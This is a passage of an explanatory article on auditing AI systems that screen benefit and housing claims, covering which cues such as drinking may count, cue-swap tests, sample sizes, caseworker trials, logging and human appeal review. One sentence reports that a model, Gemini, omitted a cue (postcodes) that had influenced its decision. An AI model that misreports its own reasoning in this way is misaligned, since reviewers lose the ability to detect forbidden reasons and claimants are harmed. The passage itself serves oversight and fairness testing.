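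| Long history of heavy drinking | Ignore | Ignore, unless it affects ability to work | Count as possible vulnerability | Count as a medical fact |
| Applies for jobs every week | Ignore | Count | Ignore | Ignore |
| Thanks the reader | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |

A general instruction for models to "ignore alcohol" would be wrong, because English housing officers may have to consider a person's drinking twice, once as a reason to give priority and once as a possible reason to limit what the council owes.

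The agency then runs cue-swap tests by removing identifying details from past files and changing one cue at a time. The result should stay the same if the rule forbids using the cue, and change in the right direction if the rule requires it. Auditors need both kinds of test, because a model that ignored the whole file would pass every test of forbidden cues. For the rent fund, changing the cause of a tenant's hardship from staff cuts to drinking should not affect the result, while raising the tenant's income above the limit should end eligibility.

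Each version of a file should go through the system several times, with claimants in different orders if the system compares them. But repeats can't make up for a small number of files. Suppose the system flags 10 per cent of ordinary files and 12 per cent of files that mention drinking. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the agency would need about 3,800 independent files in each group. Testing the same files with and without the mention of drinking can reduce that number, depending on how consistently the system treats them. A two-point difference is worth finding because it would mean 350 extra flags across 17,500 cases, the number Michigan's tool reviewed in three months, if every file mentioned drinking.

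When the software only flags or summarises, the test has to include the people who use it. The agency could randomly assign caseworkers to see a summary of one of the two versions of a file and compare their decisions. A summary might include everything relevant and still make caseworkers harsher by putting the drinking in the first line. The agency could also have some caseworkers decide from the original file alone, to check whether the model reduces their existing bias or adds to it.

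For every real case, the system should log the model version, the rule version, the instructions, the material the model read, its output, the criterion it applied and the passages it relied on. Han and colleagues recommend that models report their criterion alongside their recommendation. Reviewers can then search the log for forbidden reasons, such as a remark that an applicant seems ungrateful. The agency also needs cue-swap tests, because a model can leave out a cue that influenced it, as Gemini did with postcodes.

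The agency should try the system in a few small counties before using it statewide and look into any sudden fall in the number of people it finds eligible, as Amanda Renteria, the head of Code for America, suggested to Axios. The agency should repeat the tests whenever the model or its instructions change. Staff should also recheck a random sample of refusals from scratch. Appeals alone will miss many mistakes, because some people the agency wrongly turns away will be too ill, busy or discouraged to appeal.

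People who appeal should reach a human reviewer who has the time to read the file, the authority to overturn the decision and enough information to understand it. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care for more than a year and a half before anyone on its staff could explain how it worked. The law professor Michele Gilman told States Newsroom that claimants in Michigan's unemployment system could get a human review only by appealing to a judge, and that this review meant little because nobody could explain the system's findings. The reviewer should therefore read the original letter and reach a provisional view before seeing the model's recommendation. In the case of the tenant who drank, the reviewer should first check the arrears and the income limit, then ask whether anything else in the file should have affected the result.
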